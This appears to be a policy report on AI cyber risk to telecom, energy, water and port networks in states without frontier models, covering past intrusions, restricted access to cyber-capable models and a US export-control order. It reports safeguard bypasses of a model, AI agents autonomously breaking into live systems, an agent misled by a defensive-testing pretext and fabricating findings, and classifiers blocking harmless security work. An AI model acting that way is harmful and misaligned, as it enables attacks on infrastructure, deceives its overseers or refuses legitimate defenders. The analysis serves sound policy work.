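# AI cyber risk to telecom, infrastructure and logistics networks in countries without frontier models, and the national policies it calls for

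## The networks at stake and how they have been attacked

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance among them. Computers now run all of these. Someone who breaks into the computers can listen to phone calls, stop a turbine or delay a country's imports, and states and criminal gangs have done all three over the past ten years.

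Such attacks used to need a team of skilled people. That may be changing, because the strongest AI models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. A frontier cyber model is one of the few most capable models at a given time that can do this largely on its own. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, an American company, gave about fifty organisations access to one, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from everyone else. A scheme like this, in which the developer chooses who may use a cyber-capable model, is called a restricted access programme.

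Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so this report calls those two countries producer states. Every other country is a dependent state, which either uses models built elsewhere or has no access to them. This group includes Germany and Japan as well as Ghana and Costa Rica, and its membership looks stable. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the next leap in cyber capability as unlikely to come from outside the two producer states. A dependent state's phone, power and port systems are as open to attack as any other country's, but a foreign company or government decides whether its defenders may use the best tools for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

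### Flaws, fixes and tools

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A patch is the maker's correction, which protects a system only once the operator installs it. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know of or has not yet fixed, so operators have no patch to install.

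The infrastructure attacks described below mostly exploited flaws that had had patches for months or years, and unchanged factory passwords, which a patch can't fix. They relied less on zero-days, which get most of the attention and which frontier models are famous for finding.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a scanner. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the developer cannot later take it away from legitimate users or criminals. Running one still requires inference capacity, the computers needed to operate a trained model, but it takes far fewer computers than training does.

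### Phone networks

A mobile phone exchanges radio signals with the nearest mast, and a fibre or microwave link carries the traffic on to the telecom core, the central systems that identify subscribers and route calls and data. The core includes a database that records every SIM card and each phone's approximate location, gateways to the internet, a billing system and, in most countries, a system that police with a warrant can use to intercept communications. Large backbone routers move traffic between cities and to other operators. Engineers usually log in to this equipment remotely, through management interfaces.

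The oldest weakness is in the signalling between operators. When a subscriber travels abroad, the foreign network has to get the subscriber's identity and billing details from the home network. For much of the world's traffic, it does so through Signalling System 7 (SS7), a protocol from the 1970s, when a small group of telephone companies ran the network and had no reason to deceive each other. Equipment that follows SS7 largely accepts requests from other operators without checking them, and many more companies can now send such requests. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, has told the US telecom regulator that an outsider may be able to locate a phone, cut off its service, intercept or block its texts, and redirect or overhear its calls. Newer equipment does not remove the risk, because phones on upgraded networks may still drop back to SS7 for calls and texts (EPIC, 2024).

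*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that in June 2022 a study commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, which could be compromised from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the study secret for four years, until EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026.

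Two other types of weakness matter at least as much. Operators leave management interfaces on routers and firewalls reachable from the internet, where anyone can try to break in. They also connect their networks to each other over private links that they monitor less closely than their internet-facing connections, so an intruder in one company's network has a path into another's.

### Electricity and water

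Electricity passes from power stations and wind farms through substations, where transformers change its voltage, to the lines that serve streets and factories. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so a control room monitors the whole system and operates switches remotely. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, lists the equipment in a wind or solar farm's substation, which is normally unstaffed. A remote terminal unit sends measurements to the control room and carries out its commands. Protection relays disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. The substation also has a screen for visiting engineers, converters that connect older serial-cable equipment to a modern network, a firewall for remote access, and main and backup data links, one of which often uses the mobile network.

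Computers that control physical equipment are called operational technology, or OT. A waterworks has the same kinds of parts. Small, rugged controllers start pumps, open valves and dose chlorine, and operators in a control room may oversee dozens of unstaffed sites.

Operational technology (OT) is harder to update than office computers, which can be restarted overnight. A turbine or a treatment works may run for months without a pause, and a faulty update can stop it. Thapa and colleagues note that operators must keep old equipment running continuously with little time for testing, and that AI security research tends to assume they do not face these constraints. Known flaws therefore stay unpatched for years. Contractors also install equipment with its factory passwords, reuse one set of accounts across many sites, and allow remote access with only a password. A small water company with two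 technicians and a control system from 2005 is a typical trailing-edge organisation. It faces better-equipped attackers and cannot easily adopt AI defences.

### Ports, freight and what they depend on

At a container port, a terminal operating system records where every container is and assigns cranes and drivers their next move. A haulier books a slot before sending a truck. At the gate, cameras read the number plate and the container number, and the system checks the booking, the shipping line's release and the customs clearance before the barrier lifts. Customs runs a separate national platform where importers file declarations and pay duty. Rail and road freight companies use similar software for booking and tracking.

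Customs and port systems are vulnerable because so many users depend on so few of them. Every importer in a country files on the same customs platform, and a few vendors supply terminal software to ports worldwide. Hundreds of brokers, agents and hauliers need accounts on each system, so one stolen password may be enough to get in. When a system fails, all its users are held up, because clerks with paper forms can handle only a fraction of the normal volume.

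Ports can also stop working when a network they depend on fails. Suppose a national phone operator's core network goes down. Staff at the port gate cannot reach the customs platform to confirm that containers have been cleared, so the trucks stop. Card readers and mobile money stop working too, so importers cannot pay duty and drivers cannot buy diesel. After a day or two the yard is full, the cranes have nowhere to put incoming containers, and ships wait offshore or sail on. Electricity and water companies can no longer monitor some of their unstaffed sites remotely and have to send crews, whom they cannot phone. If the power then fails as well, the batteries at most phone masts last a few hours.

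Parts of this chain have already happened. In July 2022 Rogers, a Canadian operator, accidentally cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day when it botched an update to its core network. The outage also took down the country's debit-card network. In November 2023 the port operator DP World found an intruder in its Australian systems and disconnected them from the internet. Its cranes could still unload ships, but trucks could not get through the gates of four terminals for about three days, and some 30,000 containers piled up. Thapa and colleagues add that shared software and data can create routes for failure that are "not visible in purely physical interdependency models". For example, a ministry that maps only its cables and pipes will miss an accounting package that half its importers use.

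### Four attacks

The costliest cyberattack on record began on 27 June 2017, when a destructive program, since known as NotPetya, went out through the update channel of a Ukrainian tax program. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays, but paying did not recover the files. It spread using an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency, for which a patch had been available since March. It also used passwords collected from infected machines, which let it reach patched computers. Organisations had a warning a few weeks earlier, when another worm hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, according to Chatham House.

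Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was hit because its office in Ukraine used the tax program, though it was not the target. Within hours the company lost its booking system and the use of 17 of its 76 port terminals, and trucks queued at gates where their cargo could not be identified. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The company put its loss at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House put the damage worldwide at about $10 billion. The recovery depended on luck, because the only surviving copy of the directory that controls who may log in was in Ghana, where, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, a power cut had taken the office offline before the malware reached it.

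In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, stole data and encrypted files, then attacked other public bodies, more than two dozen in all. The ministry shut down its tax and customs platforms. Customs officers went back to paper, containers piled up at the ports, and business groups put their losses at tens of millions of dollars a day. Conti demanded $10 million, later $20 million, and the government refused. On 8 May, the day he took office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. At the end of that month a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and doctors lost access to patients' records. The customs platform did not come back until June. The attackers had not needed access to a crane, a ship or a port to disrupt trade, and a country of five million people went two months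 without its main channel for collecting revenue and clearing imports.

The Chinese state hackers that the industry calls Salt Typhoon, by contrast, broke nothing in the American phone companies they entered. Their presence there became public in the autumn of 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that by December the White House had confirmed a ninth US victim and said the campaign had given Beijing access to the private texts and calls of an unknown number of Americans. The targets included the phones of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The harm was a loss of secrecy, which is hard to value in money.

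In February 2026, FBI official Michael Machtinger estimated that Salt Typhoon's intrusions had "impacted" more than 80 countries, and said that the threat was ongoing (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026). That word is vaguer than "targeted" or "breached", which have both been used with the figure of 80 countries although a targeted country was not necessarily breached. *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (Abdullahi, 2025) puts the number of affected American organisations at more than 200. *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (DiMolfetta) reports that the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations of the group's interest.

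How the group got in matters more for policy than how far it got. The fullest technical account is a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from twelve other countries also signed. It covers activity that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The intruders targeted backbone routers and the edge routers between operators and customers, changed their settings to keep access, and used trusted links between companies to reach other networks. They had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, one of them public since 2018, and the agencies had seen no zero-days. But the agencies also call first entry a "critical information gap", so the absence of zero-days applies only to the cases investigators could reconstruct. Machtinger's account agrees, though, that basic weaknesses provided the entry points.

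Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the 2022 study on time would have let Congress impose security standards and prevent the breach. Those standards would have prevented it only if they had covered routers as well as signalling.

The same intruders have spent longer inside phone companies in dependent states. The cases in The Hacker News' *Telecom* include a large Asian operator where Chinese state hackers stayed for over four years before the security firm Sygnia found them. They also include a second group with links to China that has been infiltrating operators across the Middle East and Asia since at least 2021.

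The most recent of the four attacks was intended to be destructive. On 29 December 2025, in snow and hard frost, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. At the farms, they disabled the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. The control rooms lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. The intruders had been inside the heating plant's office network for months, and that day they tried to wipe its computers, but security software blocked the wiping program.

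Sources disagree about how close Poland came to a disaster. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, from July 2026, blames the attack on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, and says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The British figure matches the number of people who depend on the large plant for heat, so a loss of heating seems the better-supported danger, and it would have been grave in that weather. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reported that the allies' July statement also covered attempted sabotage of water treatment facilities.

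The attackers also hit another plant that morning, but nobody outside the investigation knew for months. At about seven o'clock, a steam turbine and a water treatment unit stopped at a smaller station that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the staff blamed a contractor and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, based on more than three months of work, traces the intrusion to a wind farm with no business connection to the plant. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile data network that the regional grid operator used to reach its outstations, and the network's settings let any device on it connect to any other. The intruders searched that network from the wind farm's mobile router, found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password, and used it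 to enter the plant's OT.

Here the intruders used the chain from telecom to power as an attack route, through a network the operators had regarded as safe because it was private. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this path. It found the same settings in common use in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. Staff kept the heat on by resetting the controllers and reloading backups, starting while the intruders were still inside. The intruders erased their traces at every step, and The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could retrace the route only because one router ran old software that kept its log through a reset.

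### The shortage of skilled attackers

Most of the entry points in these four cases were easy to break into, but people who knew what to do once inside were scarce. At the small Polish plant, the intruders spent eleven days looking around, tried passwords apparently by hand, worked on Christmas Day, and still failed to reach some of the machinery because their survey was incomplete. NSA, CISA and FBI link the router campaign to at least three Chinese companies that sell cyber services to the army and the intelligence ministry. Conti's internal chats, which leaked in early 2022, showed salaries, managers and a recruiting operation. Russian military intelligence has the same trouble finding staff, and the UK government describes how one of its units worked through a company to recruit hackers from universities across the country.

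So far, a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks. A gang of Conti's size can extort only so many finance ministries at once, and a state with a few hundred good operators sends them where the return is highest. Many badly defended phone companies and waterworks have been left alone because nobody with the skill had the time. AI agents could lift that limit if they can do the searching, password-testing and study of unfamiliar equipment that took people eleven days in Poland. CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written most of one of the data-wiping scripts used in that campaign. People still did the rest of the work, which is harder than writing a wiper.

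## Who may use the strongest cyber models, and the case for restricting them

If AI agents can do what only skilled intruders could do before, much depends on who gets the best ones first. For most of 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided who could use their own models. For eighteen days in June, the US Commerce Department made that decision for Anthropic, and the company's two newest models went offline for nearly everyone, including Americans.

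### From Glasswing to Fable 5

*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted access programme that Anthropic set up for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

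By then the model had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all of them with no human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being hard to break. It let an outsider crash any machine they could connect to. Another was in a line of code in a video library that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem. The model also linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the flaws in all three examples before Anthropic described them.

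OpenAI gave more people access, offering GPT-5.5 to the public and the model's full security capabilities to people it had vetted through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a more specialised model.

Before Anthropic expanded access to Mythos in June 2026, the only known user outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere were lobbying for access, or at least for a briefing. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from more than 15 countries. Some work in power, water, health care and communications. A person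 familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the countries included Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got places. The Australian trade publication IDM reported that Anthropic declined to confirm the list.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security the same day. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and it lets developers voluntarily submit powerful models for government testing before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners see it, down from 90 in a May draft, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Federal agencies have until 1 August to design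 the scheme, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing members. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block a good deal of harmless security work too, letting through only requests that looked clearly safe. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, as one reason for the caution, that Mythos took 31 minutes in Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for a Windows kernel flaw that was already public. At that speed, an operator that patches once a month is exposed for most of the month.

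### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people abroad and its own foreign staff in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for all customers and announced the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

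Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted this by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. Accounts differ on how much the bypass exposed. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reporting that it gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including the discovery of zero-days. Anthropic said the flaws found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

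Some observers suspected that officials were acting on a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and that the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in March. A grudge might explain why officials targeted Anthropic, but it is a weaker explanation for their request a fortnight later that OpenAI also hold back a model.

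Some Glasswing members kept access to an older version. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, named the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco as early testers that could still use Mythos Preview. ENISA, whose admission had become public only ten days before the order, lost its access.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, many in the Fortune 500, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying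 the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would start with a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, saying the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier. Mythos 5 had come back first for the US organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious use. Spencer Fane point out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and that his letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

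### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. US export rules let the Commerce Department write privately to one company and tell it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The department has done this fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national rather than particular buyers.

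Lutnick cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and the other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for addressing it by requiring licences for every country and every use.

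It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a company that sends those abroad has clearly exported something. But a customer in Accra who types a question receives only the answer, while the weights stay in a data centre.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why such use had fallen outside the rules. Letting a foreigner see controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and in 2016 the department explained that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its authority. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown describes as widely relied upon, it told companies that remote use of software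 was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access, and this suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

Commerce can argue that access may leak the technology, because a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak because the same rules exclude compiled programs from the definition of a release to foreigners, even though a patient engineer can work back from a compiled program to something like its source code. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the case was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

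These doubts do little to protect foreign customers. The order took effect within hours, before a court could rule on it, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without any order. An American developer that wants good relations with its government can lawfully cut off a foreign waterworks' access to its models at an official's request, whatever the courts decide about exports.

### Who can use them now

Anthropic replaced its invitation list with an application process on 6 October. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams apply for one of three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.2, the newest restricted model in the scheme, and higher tiers have less restrictive classifiers.

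| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

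The rules don't list eligible or barred countries, but an applicant needs a paid account and so must be somewhere Anthropic does business. In principle, a phone company in Ghana can get Mythos 5.2 for defensive work within days. It must prove its identity, use multi-factor login and replace its access keys every week. From 15 December it also needs a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys.

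The company would need Red Team Access to stage a mock attack on its own telecom core, and the requirements for that access favour wealthier applicants. It has to name its testing team and show evidence of a security programme, such as an international certificate, a bug bounty scheme that has run for a year, or a legal security obligation on its sector. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test. A large operator can meet these requirements, but a water company with two technicians can't. The water company may instead hire an approved security firm, whose staff run the model and hand over only the finished results.

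Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators do not need it, which is probably right for daily defence. But the most realistic rehearsals of an attack on a national grid require this tier, so a foreign grid operator that wants to run one must first satisfy US officials.

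Members without an exemption must also let Anthropic retain data on their use of the model to monitor for misuse. A telecom operator that uses the model to find weaknesses in its network may therefore leave a record of them with a foreign company. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

American public bodies get further help. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US government security teams through a cloud service built for them (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access to its cyber programme, Daybreak. It invites state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register, a list that suits American institutions better than foreign ministries.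 Anthropic also has a smaller fund that is less tied to place, offering $35 million in usage credits to open-source developers. Thailand's computer emergency team publicised it in August (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026).

So foreign defenders are in a much better position than in June, but their access is still insecure. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and Lutnick's reservation allows the US government to change its mind later. Some governments have concluded that they should bargain for guaranteed access.

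### The head-start argument

Anthropic argues that software in daily use contains serious flaws that people have missed for decades, and that a model able to find them would help attackers as well as defenders. Other developers will have such models before long, it argues, and some may release them without safeguards. The first developer to build one should therefore let the makers of the most widely used software find and fix those flaws before attackers have the tool. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within six to twelve months, so the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

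A country with no access to the strongest models can still gain from restricting them, because Microsoft and the Linux maintainers publish their fixes for everyone. An operator in Costa Rica can install a fix the same day as one in California. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's restriction on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

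OpenAI calls the same interval the defender's window. *The Defender's Window*, by its president, Greg Brockman, starts with an incident in which a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems and then into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents combined unknown flaws with leaked login details and acted without human direction. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. He expects typical attackers to have similar abilities within months, because developers have published open-weight models with cyber skills "only a few months behind the frontier". The exact length of that lag is disputed and depends on how it is measured. Brockman thinks AI may shift the economics of security in defenders' favour in the longer run, since models can learn to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that a program is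 secure.

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also warns of a "limited window" and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. The company says in *The defender's window is closing* that agents can already run long cyber operations by abusing open-weight models.

US officials had a different aim in June. According to the South China Morning Post, they feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Limiting access to a few users and expanding it slowly makes sense for keeping a weapon from adversaries, but giving defenders a head start requires many users and fast expansion, because the benefit depends on how many flaws they fix while it lasts. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most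 advanced tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 members. Commerce's ban on all foreigners may have slowed some spies, but it also stopped foreign defenders from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while both companies were telling everyone to hurry.

Glasswing's first members found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in under two months, and Anthropic reported that checking them, telling the software makers and patching them had become the bottleneck. With the same patching teams, a longer head start would mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed. It would also have done little to prevent the break-ins at phone companies and Polish wind farms, which relied on old flaws and default passwords.

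### What cheaper models can already do

Critics reply that restriction protects less than it seems to, because weaker models can do much of the same work. More than 80 security executives said in an open letter in June that the threat from the Amazon bypass was overstated. The best evidence for their side came from Anthropic, which in April had stressed how far Mythos stood above other models. Anthropic gave the task in Amazon's report to other models, and many found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating one exploit. All eight models that Anthropic names reproduced that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

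In this case, the result weakens the justification for the order, because Commerce took a product away from the whole world over something an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in finding this, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

It does not show that Haiku can do what Mythos Preview did in April. According to Anthropic, the bypass consisted of asking the model to read specific code and fix any flaws in it. Recognising a flaw in code the model has been given is easier than searching an operating system with no hint of where to look, and both are easier than combining several flaws into a working attack. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview did substantially better than the company's next-best model on CyberGym, a test of cyber skills. And Fable 5's safeguards were still in place during the bypass, so Amazon's researchers may never have reached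 the abilities that set the model apart.

Good software around a model narrows the gap. Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code, ran on its public models, and the company offers trusted security teams the search tools it built for Glasswing. Brockman tried something similar on his personal website with GPT-5.6, which was by then on public sale. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including an outdated code library and a missing setting that left his email open to forgery. It fixed them over the next hour. He thought many of the 13 were probably harmless alone, and a simple personal site is an easy subject. But the misconfigured routers at phone companies are more like the problems on his list than like a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

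Restriction therefore seems to give defenders extra time mainly with widely used software that experts have already checked closely. It does little for neglected systems, because attackers and defenders can both find obvious flaws with a public model. Tighter safeguards can even hinder defenders. CyberScoop reported that the classifier Anthropic added to get Fable 5 released would probably make the model harder to use for defence. Foreign security teams without verified status face the classifier's refusals and have to fall back on a weaker model.

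### Allies and small countries

Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, called the June order "simply cartoonish". He pointed out that the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models. The order applied equally to Britain's AI Security Institute and Russian military intelligence. When Lutnick relaxed it, he began with organisations in the United States, so an ally that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have had to wait behind them.

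Developers' own programmes have a better record. Within six months, Anthropic's programme grew from about 50 mostly American members to 200 in more than 15 countries, and then opened applications. But American companies got access first, followed by wealthy allies and India, and then most of the world. The fourteen countries named to the Financial Times include none in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

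Anthropic's method of choosing members helps to explain this without assuming ill will. It estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible test when places are scarce, but the customs platform or water company of a country of five million people can't pass it, however much harm an attack would do. Such a country has to hope that its foreign suppliers are members.

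The concern that restricting access concentrates power is harder to test. The launch partners included the three largest cloud companies and two of the best-known security vendors, which sell services to the operators without access. They could fix their own products sooner and use that advantage to win customers. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Eight months later, it still decides applications itself, alongside the US government for the top tier.

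### Whether sudden orders push customers towards China

The export-control order arrived on a Friday afternoon with no stated evidence, and foreign customers could lose access to any other American model in the same way. Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model and advised companies to prepare for controls on others. Spencer Fane, another law firm, recommended contracts that require suppliers to have a substitute ready. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would not remove the risk, since GPT-5.6 was delayed within the same month. Customers who want a supplier beyond the Commerce Department's reach will look at Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7, which had just matched Fable 5 on the flaws that led to the order.

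None of this shows that customers moved. The shutdown lasted eighteen days, Anthropic's older models worked throughout, and a hospital or port that had not yet adopted Fable 5 would have noticed nothing. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted other losses: Chinese-born researchers would go home, and investors would lose faith in American developers. Kahn reported these predictions within hours of the order, before anyone could have acted on them.

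A Chinese online service would also be subject to a foreign government, since Beijing can order a company to cut off customers as readily as Washington can. Customers can avoid that risk only by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, for which they need to find inference capacity and staff.

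## The case for guaranteed access

A government that can't run a strong model of its own can still seek a guarantee that nobody will switch off the one it rents. France made this case at the G7 summit in Evian, which began three days after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, France thought it dangerous to deny the models to allies who needed them to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. On this view, a country's defence depends on frontier models as it does on fuel and ammunition, so governments should secure access by agreement rather than rely on each operator's subscription.

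*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument for guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey in England, argue that attackers gain from frontier models and that defenders need comparable models to keep up. Because a producer state can withdraw its models within days, they conclude that a country that depends on foreign models has a security problem, even if the supplier is an ally.

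### Testing the four steps

Attackers do gain from AI. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group presented the attack to the model as defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. It got into only a few of the targets and reported made-up findings, so people had to check its results. Models have improved since. In tests from July 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the strongest models, with their safeguards off, crossed a simulated company network from end to end in six or seven attempts out of ten, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski add that attackers using AI have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. That may change, since the OpenAI agents that broke into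 Hugging Face also used a previously unknown flaw.

Whether defenders need comparable models depends on who is attacking them. Most criminals are limited to open-weight models or public ones whose safeguards they have bypassed, and a waterworks can use public models too. The intelligence service of a country that builds frontier models may have the best model its companies can build months before anyone else. A defender with a public model is at a disadvantage against that attacker. Woodward and Rogoyski call a weaker model "a floor, not parity", though they accept that much defensive work doesn't need a frontier model, including sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first.

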